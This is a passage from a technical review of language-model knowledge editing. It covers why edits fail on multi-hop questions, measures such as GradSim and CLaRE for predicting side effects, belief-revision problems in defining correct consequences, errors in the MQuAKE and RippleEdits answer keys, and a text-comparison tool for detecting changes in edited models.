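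When a question names Spain, the model looks up the capital in the early layers, at the word "Spain", but when it first has to work out that the country is Spain, it looks up the capital in deeper layers, at the end of the question. ROME and related methods change only the early lookup, so their edits tend not to affect the later one. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this with PMET, a method related to MEMIT. Edited models answered 64.29% of two-hop questions correctly when the edited fact came first in the chain and 2.93% when it came second. The unedited model had scored 50.62% and 41.72%, respectively, on its original facts.

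They then also edited deeper layers, using two-hop prompts to compute the change, and accuracy on a subset of MQuAKE questions rose from 15.9% to 28.4%. Accuracy was 15.1% with two-hop prompts on shallow layers and 17.7% with ordinary prompts on deeper layers. An edit therefore needs both the right layer and the right key, as we would expect from the ROME formula, because the key at the end of a question about Picasso differs from the key at the word "Spain".

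Zhao and colleagues found a similar division in GPT-2 Large. Across 100 two-hop questions, the lookup blocks in layers 0 to 10 mattered most for the initial retrieval. They tentatively link a separate cluster, active around layers 17 to 22, to combining the facts.

He and colleagues tested the role of depth by making ROME edits at different layers of GPT-J. They used 240 two-hop questions in which the edited fact came first and 359 in which it came second (all figures are percentages):

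| Layers edited | Two-hop questions, edited fact first | Two-hop questions, edited fact second | Edited fact asked alone, rephrased (359 cases) | CounterFact neighbors unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 79.7 | 76.3 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| 15 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 52.6 | 65.6 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 28.1 | 65.6 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 91.6 | 17.0 |

Deeper edits helped when the edited fact came second and hurt when it came first, as the account predicts. The gain from depth was small, apparently because deep edits often failed on any new wording. He and colleagues found that the cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) between the keys for an original and a rephrased prompt fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25, so a rephrased question retrieves less of a deep edit.

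The six-layer edit scored higher on average only because of questions where the edited fact came second. When the edited fact came first, accuracy fell from 28.3% to 23.3%. The edit also harmed facts other than the neighbors in the last column. Among the 359 cases, the share in which the model still correctly answered the other, unedited question in the chain fell from 74.9% to 50.1%.

Finetuned models fail on the opposite questions, where the new object is only a step toward the answer. Shi traced the failure to the internal state at the phrase that stands for the new object. In the Lipnitskaya example, the model can get the official language right only if the state at the phrase for her country represents Latvia by the time the model uses that phrase. Qwen2.5-7B starts to use the phrase in the early to middle layers and finishes at layer 24 of 28. At that layer, the state was closer to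 the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit and in only 38% after finetuning. The finetuned model can produce the word "Latvia", but in most cases the rest of its computation still uses the old country.

Shi then replaced that one state with the state the unedited model produces when it reads the new entity's name in a neutral sentence. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the editing method, to about 55%. Using a state for the old entity or an unrelated one instead gave at most 20%. Because Shi changed only that state, the result is causal evidence, unlike most of the evidence in this area.

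The layer-order account is less certain for longer chains and newer models. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the layer at which each entity in a chain first becomes readable in GPT-J and Llama3-8B. They found the expected order for two-hop questions, but for four-hop questions the final answer often became readable before the entities that should lead to it. In Llama3-8B, the answer became readable at the end of the question at layer 4.2 on average, and the first intermediate entity became readable at the subject's name at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues conclude that models recall many possible facts early and select among them later, rather than working strictly step by step.

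The layers that matter for multi-hop recall also vary between models. According to *ACE* (2025), they are the same for every domain of knowledge in GPT-J but differ between domains in Qwen3-8B. An edit at a fixed depth may therefore not reach the same kinds of consequence in every model, or even for every topic in one model.

### Gradient similarity

A more general approach is to ask whether two facts depend on the same weights. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed a measure called GradSim:

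GradSim(x, y) = cos( ∇θ P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇θ P(a_y | q_y) )

Here x is the edited fact and y is a related one, each with a question q and an answer a, and θ is the model's weights. P(a | q) is the probability the model gives to the answer. Its gradient ∇θ lists how much and in which direction each weight affects that probability. GradSim is close to 1 if the same changes to the weights would raise both probabilities, and close to 0 if the two facts depend on the weights in unrelated ways.

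Calculus supports the idea for very small changes to the weights. Moving the weights against the gradient of one answer's probability also lowers the probability of any other answer whose gradient points the same way. This explains why the old answer to a related question should become less likely after an edit, but not why the correct new answer should replace it. Edits also change the weights by larger amounts, so the argument may not hold for them.

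Qin and colleagues tested GradSim on ROME and MEMIT edits of GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, using questions from RippleEdits. They measured propagation by how often the right new answer appeared in 50 sampled answers and by how much its log-probability rose. GradSim correlated positively with propagation in every setting, with Pearson coefficients of up to 0.85. The results form two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. A pooled correlation can be high mainly because two clusters are far apart, so GradSim may rank the consequences of successful edits less accurately than these correlations suggest.

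The correlation holds only for facts that should change. For preservation and relation specificity, the two RippleEdits criteria for facts that should stay fixed, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in log-probability. They take this as a sign that GradSim is specific to ripple effects in the original sense of changes that the edit entails. This leaves testers without a prediction for the facts that should stay the same, which the ground truth must also include.

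Three kinds of failure show what GradSim tracks. In each case, the edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, or does something similar:

- **Negation.** The edited model completes "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria" as well. The probabilities for the statement and its negation rise almost in proportion, and GradSim between the two is very high.
- **Over-ripple.** Asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the model answers "Syria" where "Arabic" would be right. For the language question, the wrong answer "Syria" has a much higher gradient similarity to the edit than the right answer "Arabic".
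- **Transfer between languages.** After an edit in one language, Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English, often gives a wrong answer to the same question in the other. GradSim between the two versions is mostly near zero.

The paper's results link very low GradSim to only one of the three failures, failed transfer between languages, although its abstract links it to all three. Negation fails because similarity is high, and over-ripple occurs because the wrong answer is more similar than the right one. The introduction gives a better account, predicting that facts stored in similar places will change together even if they are unrelated or contradict each other. Whether high similarity helps or does harm therefore depends on whether the two answers should move together or apart.

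Over-ripple is also common after rank-one edits. He et al. took two-hop questions whose first hop is the edited fact and measured how often the new object displaced a correct final answer. They removed the new object from the model's list of likely answers and counted how many more questions it then answered correctly. In the unedited GPT-J, the corresponding intermediate answer blocked 3.2% of the answers that would otherwise have been correct. This rose to 29.8% after one ROME edit at layer 5 and to 55.8% after the six-layer edit. A tester who sees the new object in answers to neighboring questions should therefore suspect over-ripple before concluding that the model has drawn an inference.

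### Damage to facts with no logical link

Collateral change is harder to find because nothing in the edited fact indicates where to look. One guess is that it affects facts about closely connected entities. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tests this on GPT-2 XL with 30,319 triples about 10,571 entities. The paper uses "ripple effect" for any unwanted change to other facts, and measures it as the change in perplexity, which rises as the model gives a sentence lower probability.

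They compared two maps of the same facts. A knowledge graph links entities that share a fact, and a similarity graph links triples that have similar embeddings (numerical representations of their text). The table gives the change in perplexity after a single edit, for edits chosen from a closely connected region of the knowledge graph:

| Method | Knowledge graph: directly linked | Knowledge graph: unconnected | Similarity graph: directly linked | Similarity graph: unconnected |
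|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 5.77 | 10.54 | 10.99 | 8.94 |
| Finetuning (constrained) | −2.30 | 1.86 | 1.27 | −0.66 |
| MEND | 0.86 | 1.66 | 0.72 | −0.07 |
| ROME | −2.20 | 4.69 | 1.05 | −0.96 |
| MEMIT | 0.62 | −4.10 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

Four of the five methods damaged facts unconnected to the edit in the knowledge graph more than facts directly linked to it. In the similarity graph, every method damaged directly linked facts more than unconnected ones, though the difference was very small for MEMIT. Wang and colleagues conclude that distance in a knowledge graph is not consistently related to damage.

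Similarity is a better predictor, but still a rough one. Wang and colleagues also made 100 MEMIT edits in sequence and connected each edited entity to the entities it had affected most. Links in the resulting network were spread fairly evenly, whereas links in the similarity graph were concentrated on a few entities, much as in the ordinary knowledge graph. All of these results come from one small model released in 2019.

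Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, compare facts inside the model instead. Their measure, CLaRE, runs the unedited model on a prompt for each fact and records the internal state h at the last piece of the subject's name. The layer is the deepest of those that earlier work identified as storing facts, about a third of the way through the network. The score for two facts i and j is the cosine similarity of these states:

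CLaRE(i, j) = cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)

They collected 11,427 facts from three datasets, including MQuAKE and RippleEdits. For each of three models (GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama3-8B) they took 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and a control fact, and applied five editing methods. They measured two changes in each control fact: how far the model's raw scores for all possible next words moved, and how much the log-probability of the original answer changed in either direction. The table gives the range of rank correlations over the five methods, where 1 would mean that the measure puts the pairs in exactly the right order:

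| Model | Change measured | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | All next-word scores | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.85 to 0.92 |
| GPT-2 XL | Original answer | 0.53 to 0.56 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| GPT-J | All next-word scores | 0.63 to 0.69 | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| GPT-J | Original answer | 0.51 to 0.60 | 0.80 to 0.85 |
| Llama3-8B | All next-word scores | 0.39 to 0.47 | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Llama3-8B | Original answer | 0.31 to 0.47 | 0.70 to 0.80 |

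These correlations are high, but several features of the study make them look better than they would in practice. Most pairs of facts have moderate scores and hardly affect each other, but Baser and colleagues chose pairs that cover a broad range of effects. Including many strongly affected pairs tends to raise a correlation. All five editing methods also belong to the ROME family, which attaches a new fact to the state at the subject's name, the same place where CLaRE measures similarity. The results therefore give little reason to expect CLaRE to work for finetuning. The paper is also inconsistent about Llama3-8B. A separate analysis by layer, on what it describes as the same pairs, gives correlations of only 0.62 to 0.71 for the next-word scores.

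Baser and colleagues found that GradSim correlates with changes in control facts, although Qin and colleagues found no such correlation for facts that should stay fixed. Qin and colleagues kept the sign of the change, so increases and decreases could cancel out, while Baser and colleagues used only its size. A measure may well indicate that an edit will disturb a fact without indicating whether the model will become more or less confident of it.

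CLaRE has the same limit. It predicts the size of a change, not its direction or the new answer. It also cannot distinguish facts that should change after an edit from facts that should stay the same when both concern the same subject. In "Leonardo DiCaprio speaks" and "Leonardo DiCaprio was born in", the model's state at the name is identical, so both facts receive the same score against an edit to DiCaprio's citizenship.

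Low scores are more informative than high ones, which is the most useful result for a tester. Across models and methods, Baser and colleagues found very little change below a score of about 0.7, with few exceptions. Above that level, the changes grew quickly but also varied much more. When an edit changed the capital of Denmark to London, the log-probability of Stockholm as the capital of Sweden changed by only 0.07 in GPT-2 XL, although the pair scored 0.88. Some of the other changes they list as minimal are larger than that word suggests. Changing Germany's official language to English shifted the log-probability of "Polish" for Poland by 1.43, which is about a fourfold change in probability if the logarithms are natural.

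Facts also differ greatly in how many others they are linked to. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's British citizenship scores above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts, or 11% of the collection. Links often join facts about different subjects, as 87.9% of them do in one cluster of 1,149 facts about 397 subjects. A tester who wants an edit with few side effects could use these scores to avoid facts like Winslet's citizenship, which look harmless to edit but are linked to many others.

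### Which neighborhoods change

Huang and colleagues studied both wanted and unwanted changes by applying five editing methods to GPT-J, one edit at a time. For each edit, they built one set of related facts that should change and another that should stay the same. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, and a slightly larger share of the facts that should have stayed the same became wrong.

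Before editing, they computed three measures for each edit:

- *Key proximity* is the average cosine similarity between the key of the edited fact and the keys of its neighbors, at the edited layer.
- *Gradient similarity* is close to GradSim, but uses log-probabilities and only the weights of the edited layer.
- *Density* is high when the keys of the facts that should stay fixed lie close together. It is the inverse of their average squared distance from their mean.

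They divided the edits into three equal groups for each measure and compared the groups:

| Measure | As it rises, wanted changes | As it rises, unwanted changes |
|---|---|---|
| Key proximity | Increase, then can fall again | Increase |
| Gradient similarity | Increase for most methods | Show a weaker relation |
| Density | Show no comparable increase | Increase most clearly |

The fall at high key proximity fits the ROME formula, under which two facts with nearly the same key receive nearly the same shift. This is a problem if one answer should become a city and the other a language. The results for gradient similarity broadly agree with those of Qin and colleagues, since in both studies it predicts wanted changes better than unwanted ones. A fact is also at greater risk if it sits in a dense region, which comparing pairs of facts would miss.

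### How far a forecast can go

These measures work for groups of facts, but a before-and-after test with one edit needs predictions about particular facts. Even the best GradSim correlation, 0.85, leaves 28% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error of a forecast based on it would be about half that of always predicting the average. The comparison by Huang and colleagues is coarser still, because it reports averages for each third of the edits. None of these studies reports how often a forecast made before the edit was right about a particular fact.

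Most of the evidence is also correlational, as Qin, Baser and Huang and their colleagues all acknowledge. Similar internal states might cause two facts to change together, or the similarity and the joint change might both result from something else, such as how often the entities appear together in the training text. A correlation found with one model and editing method may therefore not hold for another. Firmer evidence comes from the algebra of the ROME update and from experiments in which Zhang and colleagues, and Shi, changed internal states directly. These results explain why certain kinds of consequence tend to fail, but they aren't enough to predict whether a model will answer an individual question correctly. For example, after editing with PMET, 2.93% of answers were still right in the worst category, two-hop questions whose edited fact comes second.

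A tester can still make some forecasts with reasonable confidence. After a ROME edit, the model will usually give the new answer to close rephrasings of the edited prompt. It will usually give the old answer, or another wrong answer, to a chained question that doesn't name the edited subject. A fact with a low CLaRE score is likely to be undisturbed. Forecasts about other facts concerning the edited subject are much less reliable, although a tester would most naturally include those facts in an answer key.

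If the tester can write a question down, asking the edited model is better than forecasting its answer. A forecast is mainly useful for choosing which fact to edit and, after the edit, for deciding which of many thousands of possible questions to ask.

### When the answer key comes from inside the model

Using a predictor to fill in the answer key creates another problem if the predictor reads the model's internal states. Suppose a tester uses CLaRE to list the facts that an edit should disturb, then tests a tool that looks for disturbed facts by comparing activations at the same layer. The tool could match the key almost perfectly because it and CLaRE rely on the same similarities. For the Danish edit, both might list the capital of Sweden as disturbed, and the tool would be marked correct even though that fact barely changed.

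Disagreement would be no easier to interpret. If the tool correctly reported no change for Sweden, it would still be wrong according to the key. CLaRE and GradSim are also claims about what a model's internals mean, so they need validation as much as the tool does. The same caution applies to the explanations of multi-hop failure. Zhang and colleagues relied on the logit lens, while Liu and colleagues used Patchscopes, which inserts an internal state into a second prompt and has the model put it into words. A tester evaluating either technique shouldn't take the expected answer from a theory based on that technique.

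The ROME formula is less prone to this problem because it follows from a weight change that the tester made and can inspect. It could provide ground truth for a narrow claim, such as how far one layer's output moves for a given input, but not for a claim about what the model now represents as true of Sweden.

A tester can avoid circular reasoning by validating the predictor against behavior. The tester makes a set of practice edits with the same model and editing method, predicts which answers will change, and compares the predictions with the edited models' answers. If the predictor does well, the tester can use it to select questions for the real test. The answer key should then be based on the answers of the original and edited models, not on the predictor's scores.

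## Is it settled which facts ought to change?

It is settled only for some facts, those that follow directly from an edit. For example, if Rishi Sunak is prime minister, then his wife is the prime minister's wife. Beyond such cases, nobody has a complete list of the facts that should change, and many facts have no single correct new answer. A tester would therefore lack a complete set of correct answers even if the editing method worked perfectly. Benchmarks avoid this problem by testing only a few close consequences, but many of the answers they list are wrong.

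*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes twelve open problems with editing, most of which bear on which facts should change after an edit. It treats editing as a form of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should fit new information into what it already believes.

### Edits that leave their consequences open

If an edit makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots, Obama could be Canadian, Trudeau could be American, or both could come from a third country. The edit does not settle which, so it is unclear what probability the edited model should give to "American" when asked for Obama's nationality.

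Philosophers have argued for decades over an older version of this example, which W. V. Quine published in 1950. If the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or Verdi French? A common approach is to look at the possible worlds most similar to ours where they are compatriots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* contrasts two answers. David Lewis held that neither claim is true, because distinct worlds can be equally similar to ours. Robert Stalnaker held that "similar" is vague, and that each way of making it precise makes one of the two claims true, but not always the same one.

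A tester can't specify a nationality for Obama on either view, but can still require that the model give Obama and Trudeau the same nationality, whichever it is. This requirement is a metamorphic relation. The tester can use it to check whether the model is consistent without deciding which answers should have changed.

Editing datasets mostly avoid such cases by naming a new object for each fact, but the ambiguity returns in the facts that follow from the edit, such as who would succeed Sunak as chancellor. Looking up what really happened doesn't fully solve this. Jeremy Hunt was chancellor in April 2023, but Liz Truss had appointed him before Sunak took office, so he didn't become chancellor because Sunak became prime minister.

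Datasets also supply each edit as a bare prompt and answer, with no source or surrounding conversation. Hase and colleagues give the example "The Space Needle is in London", which could mean that someone moved the tower or that it always stood there. If someone moved it, it was still built in Seattle for the 1962 World's Fair, but if it always stood in London, it probably was not. The correct answers to related questions therefore depend on how the tester reads the edit.

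For some edits, nobody could begin to list the consequences. If the moon were made of cheese, the history of the solar system would have to be different, and perhaps the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Hase and colleagues would like to test editing methods on such central beliefs because they should be the hardest to change, but there is no standard for judging the results of these edits.

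Someone testing an interpretability tool can avoid such beliefs by editing a minor fact, but the model has to recall that fact reliably. Cohen and colleagues note that models often don't know facts about obscure entities.

### Consequences that are only probable

Many facts make others more likely without guaranteeing them. Suppose biologists discover a new species, and an edit tells the model that it is a vertebrate. How likely should the model now think it is that the species is venomous? Hase and colleagues give several reasons why human annotators cannot supply the answer. Most people lack the expertise, experts may reasonably disagree, and people are poor at estimating probabilities. Combining their estimates doesn't necessarily help, because if half the annotators say 10% and the other half say 90%, the average is 50%, which none of them believes.

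A model can also express uncertainty in two ways. It can assign 80% probability to "Cowboy Carter" as the name of Beyoncé's latest album, or it can write that it is 80% sure. An edit may change one without changing the other, and Hase and colleagues point out that nobody knows which of them reflects what the model believes. An answer key that lists probabilities has to specify whether it means the ones the model assigns or the ones it writes.

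The right conclusion also depends on what else the model believes. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a green apple should count as evidence that all ravens are black. How strong that evidence is depends on how many objects one thinks remain unseen. If the apple was the last unseen object, and all the ravens seen so far were black, the claim is now certain. If billions of objects remain, the apple hardly matters. Two rational people who disagree about how many objects remain can therefore draw different conclusions from the same observation.

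Which facts ought to change also depends on what the model has already learned. Suppose an edit changes a person's employer to Pixar, and the model wrongly places Pixar's headquarters in San Francisco. After the edit, that model should place the person's employer in San Francisco, although an answer key based on Wikidata would list Emeryville. MQuAKE and RippleEdits reduce this problem by checking that the model recalls the other facts needed for each question. They don't check the rest of what it has learned, which could justify rejecting the expected conclusion.

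Hase and colleagues recommend finding out a model's background beliefs by prompting it or by using a probe. Using a probe is circular if the ground truth is meant to test probes.

Some facts are too vague to have a definite set of consequences. CounterFact includes a prompt about Tom Hanks's profession, with "actor" as the answer, but Hase and colleagues found that a Google search lists 13 professions for him. If an edit replaces "actor" with another profession, it is unclear whether Hanks has stopped acting or has taken a second job. Under the preservation criterion in RippleEdits, his other professions should remain, but a test that compares only the old and new answers treats the new one as a replacement.

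Finally, it is disputed whether language models have beliefs that should obey rules of rationality. Hase and colleagues discuss the view that a model imitates the many people who wrote its training text and has no single set of beliefs, and the view that it is more like a database. Either view gives less reason to expect a model to keep its answers consistent after an edit. The entailed changes would then describe what a rational person should conclude, and missing them would not count as a failure by the model.

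### What belief revision theory offers

Philosophers and computer scientists have developed formal theories of belief revision since the 1980s. The dominant one is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), AGM represents what an agent believes as a set of sentences K, which includes everything that follows logically from them. To accept a new sentence p, the agent removes enough from K that it no longer implies "not p", then adds p and whatever follows:

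K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Here \* stands for revision, ÷ for removal, + for addition and ¬ for "not". Among other things, the theory requires the result to contain p and to be consistent unless p contradicts itself. If p does not conflict with K, the agent must keep every belief in K.

These rules do not determine what to remove. Take an agent who believes that Obama is American, that Trudeau is Canadian, and that an American and a Canadian are not compatriots. To accept that the two men are compatriots, the agent can give up Obama's nationality or Trudeau's. AGM leaves this choice to a "selection function", which picks the beliefs most worth keeping:

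- If it keeps Obama's nationality, Trudeau becomes American.
- If it keeps Trudeau's, Obama becomes Canadian.
- If it ranks the two options equally, the agent keeps only what they have in common, and concludes that both men are American or both are Canadian.

All three outcomes satisfy the basic rules of the theory, so the rules cannot tell a tester which one belongs in the answer key.

Gärdenfors later proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and giving up the least useful first. This protects a law of nature against a single conflicting observation, but it doesn't help us choose between two facts of the same kind, such as the nationalities of two politicians.

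AGM also treats belief as all or nothing, so it can't answer the question about the venomous species. Bayesian theories can, because they work with degrees of belief, and Hase and colleagues accept them as the standard for rational belief revision. But a Bayesian calculation needs a starting probability for every relevant claim, and nobody can supply all of those for facts about the real world.

### A constructed world with computable answers

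Hase and colleagues therefore built a simplified world in which they could calculate what a rational agent should believe after an edit. They took entities and ten relations from Wikidata and arranged the relations in five pairs, each with an "upstream" relation that influences a "downstream" one. For example, where a person studied influences their occupation, and their place of birth influences their citizenship.

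They then generated a training text about this world. For each fact they wrote ten short sentences. At least six named the main object, and the rest could name other objects. They added statements labeled true or false, and sentences joined with "and", "or" and "not". The text contained 100,000 facts and 204 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained a model with 83 million parameters on this text alone, until it had memorized more than 90% of the facts.

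The reference for correct answers is a Bayesian model fitted to the same text. It starts with a count of one for every possible object and adds one to an object's count for each sentence that names it. An object's probability is its share of the total count. The model treats an edit as enough extra sentences naming the new object to raise that object's probability to at least 0.95.

For a downstream fact, the reference considers every possible upstream fact and weights each by its probability:

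p(o_d | s) = Σ p(o_d | o_u) · p(o_u | s)

In the education example, s is a person, o_u is a school, o_d is an occupation, and the sum is over all schools. Suppose an edit makes it 95% probable that Arthur Green studied at a certain school of architecture. Suppose also that 90% of that school's graduates are architects, compared with 40% at the only other school he might have attended. The probability that Green is an architect should then be:

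0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.875

If the first school had a 5% probability before the edit, the probability that Green is an architect was 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.425. The edit should roughly double that probability, but not raise it to 1. An answer key that listed just "architect" as the new answer would not reflect this.

Hase and colleagues created 5,000 test cases. They edited the model with a form of finetuning that they describe as extremely similar to ROME in this setting. The table shows how often the model's answer agreed with the most probable answer according to the reference, which they updated after each edit:

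| Question | All edits: before | All edits: after | Downstream answer should change: before | Downstream answer should change: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Possible downstream fact, same subject | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Same relation, different subject | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Other relation, different subject | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

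The edits always worked on the exact prompt and hardly affected other subjects. But where an edit should have changed a downstream answer, accuracy on that answer fell from 0.97 to 0.01. For example, Hase and colleagues changed the university that Grace Stone Coates had attended. In the constructed world, this should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the edited model's answer did not change. The model also did not label as true the statement that she had attended the new university, although it named that university when asked where she had studied.

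The correct answer changed between the two measurements, so a model that kept its old answers would show the same drop to 0.01. The drop therefore does not mean that the edits destroyed the downstream facts. The model's probabilities for these facts were also inaccurate before the edit, when they differed from the reference by 0.34 on average, compared with 0.59 after it.

For a before-and-after test, this result matters more than the difficulty of listing consequences. Even though the tester has an exact list here, a tool that correctly reported the model's downstream answers would contradict that list in 99% of these cases.

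The size of the failure may not carry over to other models. Hase and colleagues used one editing method and a very small model, which had not learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean. They acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

The reference is also only one of several possible Bayesian models, and it makes the questionable assumption that a person's occupation depends only on where they studied. The training text also states people's occupations directly, but the reference uses those sentences only as evidence about a school's graduates in general. A different Bayesian model could give those sentences more weight, so that Coates would still be a producer wherever she studied. Some answers counted as the language model's failures would then be correct.

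The pairing of relations is also partly arbitrary. Hase and colleagues chose the pairs by how often relations occur together in Wikidata, which is why a time zone depends on a sport in their world. So even here, the correct consequences depend on choices the researchers made when building the world.

### Errors in MQuAKE's answers

Benchmarks for real models cannot calculate their answers this way, and the answers they list contain many errors.

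Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DeepEdit*, found a serious problem in the subset of 3,000 MQuAKE questions that most studies use. Each question comes with its own edits, and its listed answer takes only those into account. But researchers often apply the edits for many questions at once, and an edit for one question can change the right answer to another. With all the edits in place, the listed answers to 998 of the 3,000 questions are wrong, so a model that handled every edit and consequence perfectly would score only about 67%. Wang and colleagues removed the affected questions, which left 2,002.

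*MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a fuller audit and gives an example of such a conflict. One edit makes Black Speech, a language J. R. R. Tolkien invented, the official language of Helsinki. Another edit, which belongs to a different question, makes William Shakespeare the creator of Finnish. That question asks who created the official language of the city where the games company Housemarque has its headquarters. The city is Helsinki, and the listed answer is Shakespeare, but with both edits in place the answer should be Tolkien.

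They also counted several other kinds of error. Zhong and colleagues, who created MQuAKE, released a corrected subset in September 2024, but it fixed only some of them:

| Problem | Original subset (3,000 questions) | Corrected subset (3,000) | Real changes, 2021 to 2023 (1,868) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong because of another question's edits, with all edits applied | 998 | 0 | 1 |
| Question should have kept its old answer, but the edits for 100 other questions change it | 2,013 | 1,643 | 1,421 |
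| All three phrasings leave out part of the chain | 672 | 633 | 233 |
| Duplicate question | 4 | 17 | 4 |

The first kind of error affects the original MQuAKE experiment that inserted all the edits together, so MEMIT's low score there is partly due to errors in the answer key. Tests that apply one question's edits at a time, as most of the original experiments did, avoid this problem.

The second kind matters if the tester also asks questions that the edits were not supposed to affect. The original experiments didn't include such questions, but a before-and-after test has to, because a tool should also report correctly what stayed the same. For example, the edit for one question makes the actor Kamal Haasan an American citizen, but the listed answer to another question, about which continent his country is on, is still Asia. These conflicts can arise even when the tester applies the edits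 for just one question. In the audit, the edits for one randomly chosen question changed the correct answers to 29 others in the set of real changes and to 62 in the full set of 9,218. In the subset of 3,000, the chosen question affected no others.

Questions that leave out a link in the chain of facts cause errors no matter how few edits the tester makes. For example, one question should ask for the religion of the theologian Albert Mohler's employer, but all three phrasings ask for Mohler's own religion. If an edit gives Mohler a new employer, the answer key may list a new religion, but a model that answers the question as written need not change its answer. Missing links affect 22% of the original subset and 31% of the full set.

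These errors can hide real differences between methods. Zhong, Lu and colleagues repaired the original subset and used both versions to compare MeLLo with their own method, GWalk, which also keeps edits in an external store. With the edits for 1,000 questions in place, MeLLo scored about 14% on both versions, while GWalk scored 36% on the original and 57% on the repaired one. The repair probably made little difference to MeLLo's score because MeLLo got most of the affected questions wrong anyway. Zhong, Lu and colleagues also had a language model rewrite all the questions, so part of GWalk's gain may come from the new wording.

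The original subset remained in use after the correction. *CaKE* (2025), which introduced the finetuning method of that name, evaluates it on both versions.

### Gaps in RippleEdits

None of these studies audits RippleEdits in comparable detail, but the way Cohen and colleagues built it leaves room for similar errors. For each relation, they listed by hand the other relations that depend on it and wrote a rule to work out the new answers. Any relation not on the list counts as one that should stay the same.

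These decisions can be hard to make consistently. In the Prince example, a new sibling should leave his mother unchanged. But in describing how they generated the questions, Cohen and colleagues give the example rule that a person's mother is also the mother of that person's siblings. Under this rule, Prince's mother should become the mother of his new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Neither answer is certain, because half-siblings may have different mothers. An answer key could therefore list the same fact as one that must change or one that must not.

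Cohen and colleagues checked a random sample of 200 questions. All were meaningful (none asked for the capital of a person, for example), and 98.5% were grammatical. The check did not cover whether the listed answers follow from the edits.

"Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models" acknowledges that Wikidata may be incomplete or out of date, and suggests using the model's own knowledge instead. The answer key would then reflect the model's background beliefs, but it would also include its mistakes.

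RippleEdits also does not test whether an edit leaves distant facts unchanged. For example, changing the capital of France should not affect the population of Poland. Cohen and colleagues explain that such a test would be hard to build, because there are so many facts to consider and it is unclear how to determine automatically which ones an edit should affect.

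## What do comparison tools report about edited models?

Comparison tools report many changes that nobody requested, and at least some of these reports are right. The best-documented case is the text-comparison tool by Pope and colleagues. After ten knowledge edits, it reported that the edited model kept drifting to the topics of Albania and the Soviet Union, which fits the edited facts and is probably correct. It also reported that the model had become more likely to justify harm, but this has no connection with the edited facts and the evidence for it is weak. Most tools that read activations or weights have faced an easier test, because researchers scored them only on the requested change.

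### How the text comparison works

Pope and colleagues built their tool to find side effects that nobody had thought to test for. It compares an original and a modified model in four steps:

1. Sort a large set of prompts into groups by topic, and have both models answer them with the same settings.
2. For each group, give a language model (GPT-5) about 20 answers from each model and have it describe the difference in up to 100 words.
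3. Check the description on other answers from the same group. A second language model (from the Qwen3 family) reads the description and one answer at a time. It does not know which model wrote the answer, and rates from 0 to 100 how well it fits the original model.
4. Keep the descriptions that tell the two models apart better than chance, and have GPT-5 sum them up as themes.

The third step produces an AUC, the probability that a random answer from the original model gets a higher rating than a random answer from the modified one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. With so many descriptions, some would pass by luck, so Pope and colleagues apply a correction that keeps the expected share of passes that are due to luck at 5% or less. They call the descriptions that pass "validated".

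To check whether the tool could find planted changes, Pope and colleagues compared two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. One answered normally, and the other was prompted to answer like a person with a certain trait, such as a narcissist or a believer in Hinduism. They tested each of 36 traits four times, and the tool had to find the trait from prompts about the other 35. For example, when the prompts concerned same-sex attraction, it described the second copy as answering through a "Hindu-dharma lens".

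Another model then judged whether each description matched the planted trait. It agreed with one human rater on 77% of a sample and with a second on 83%, while the two raters agreed with each other on 77%. At least one description matched in every run, and on average 65% of the prompt groups produced a match. The share was lowest, at 10%, for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model rarely expressed even when instructed to, and highest, at 88%, for a wish to influence the world.

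It is lenient to count a run as a success when one description in 35 matches, so the 65% is more informative. The other descriptions weren't necessarily wrong, since most named related but less specific traits, and they still separated the two copies with an average AUC of 0.90. The check shows that the tool can find a planted change, but it can't measure the tool's false alarm rate, because nobody knows everything else the instruction changed. The planted traits were also much easier to detect than the effects of an edit. Validated descriptions averaged an AUC of 0.94 for the traits and 0.63 to 0.71 for the edits.

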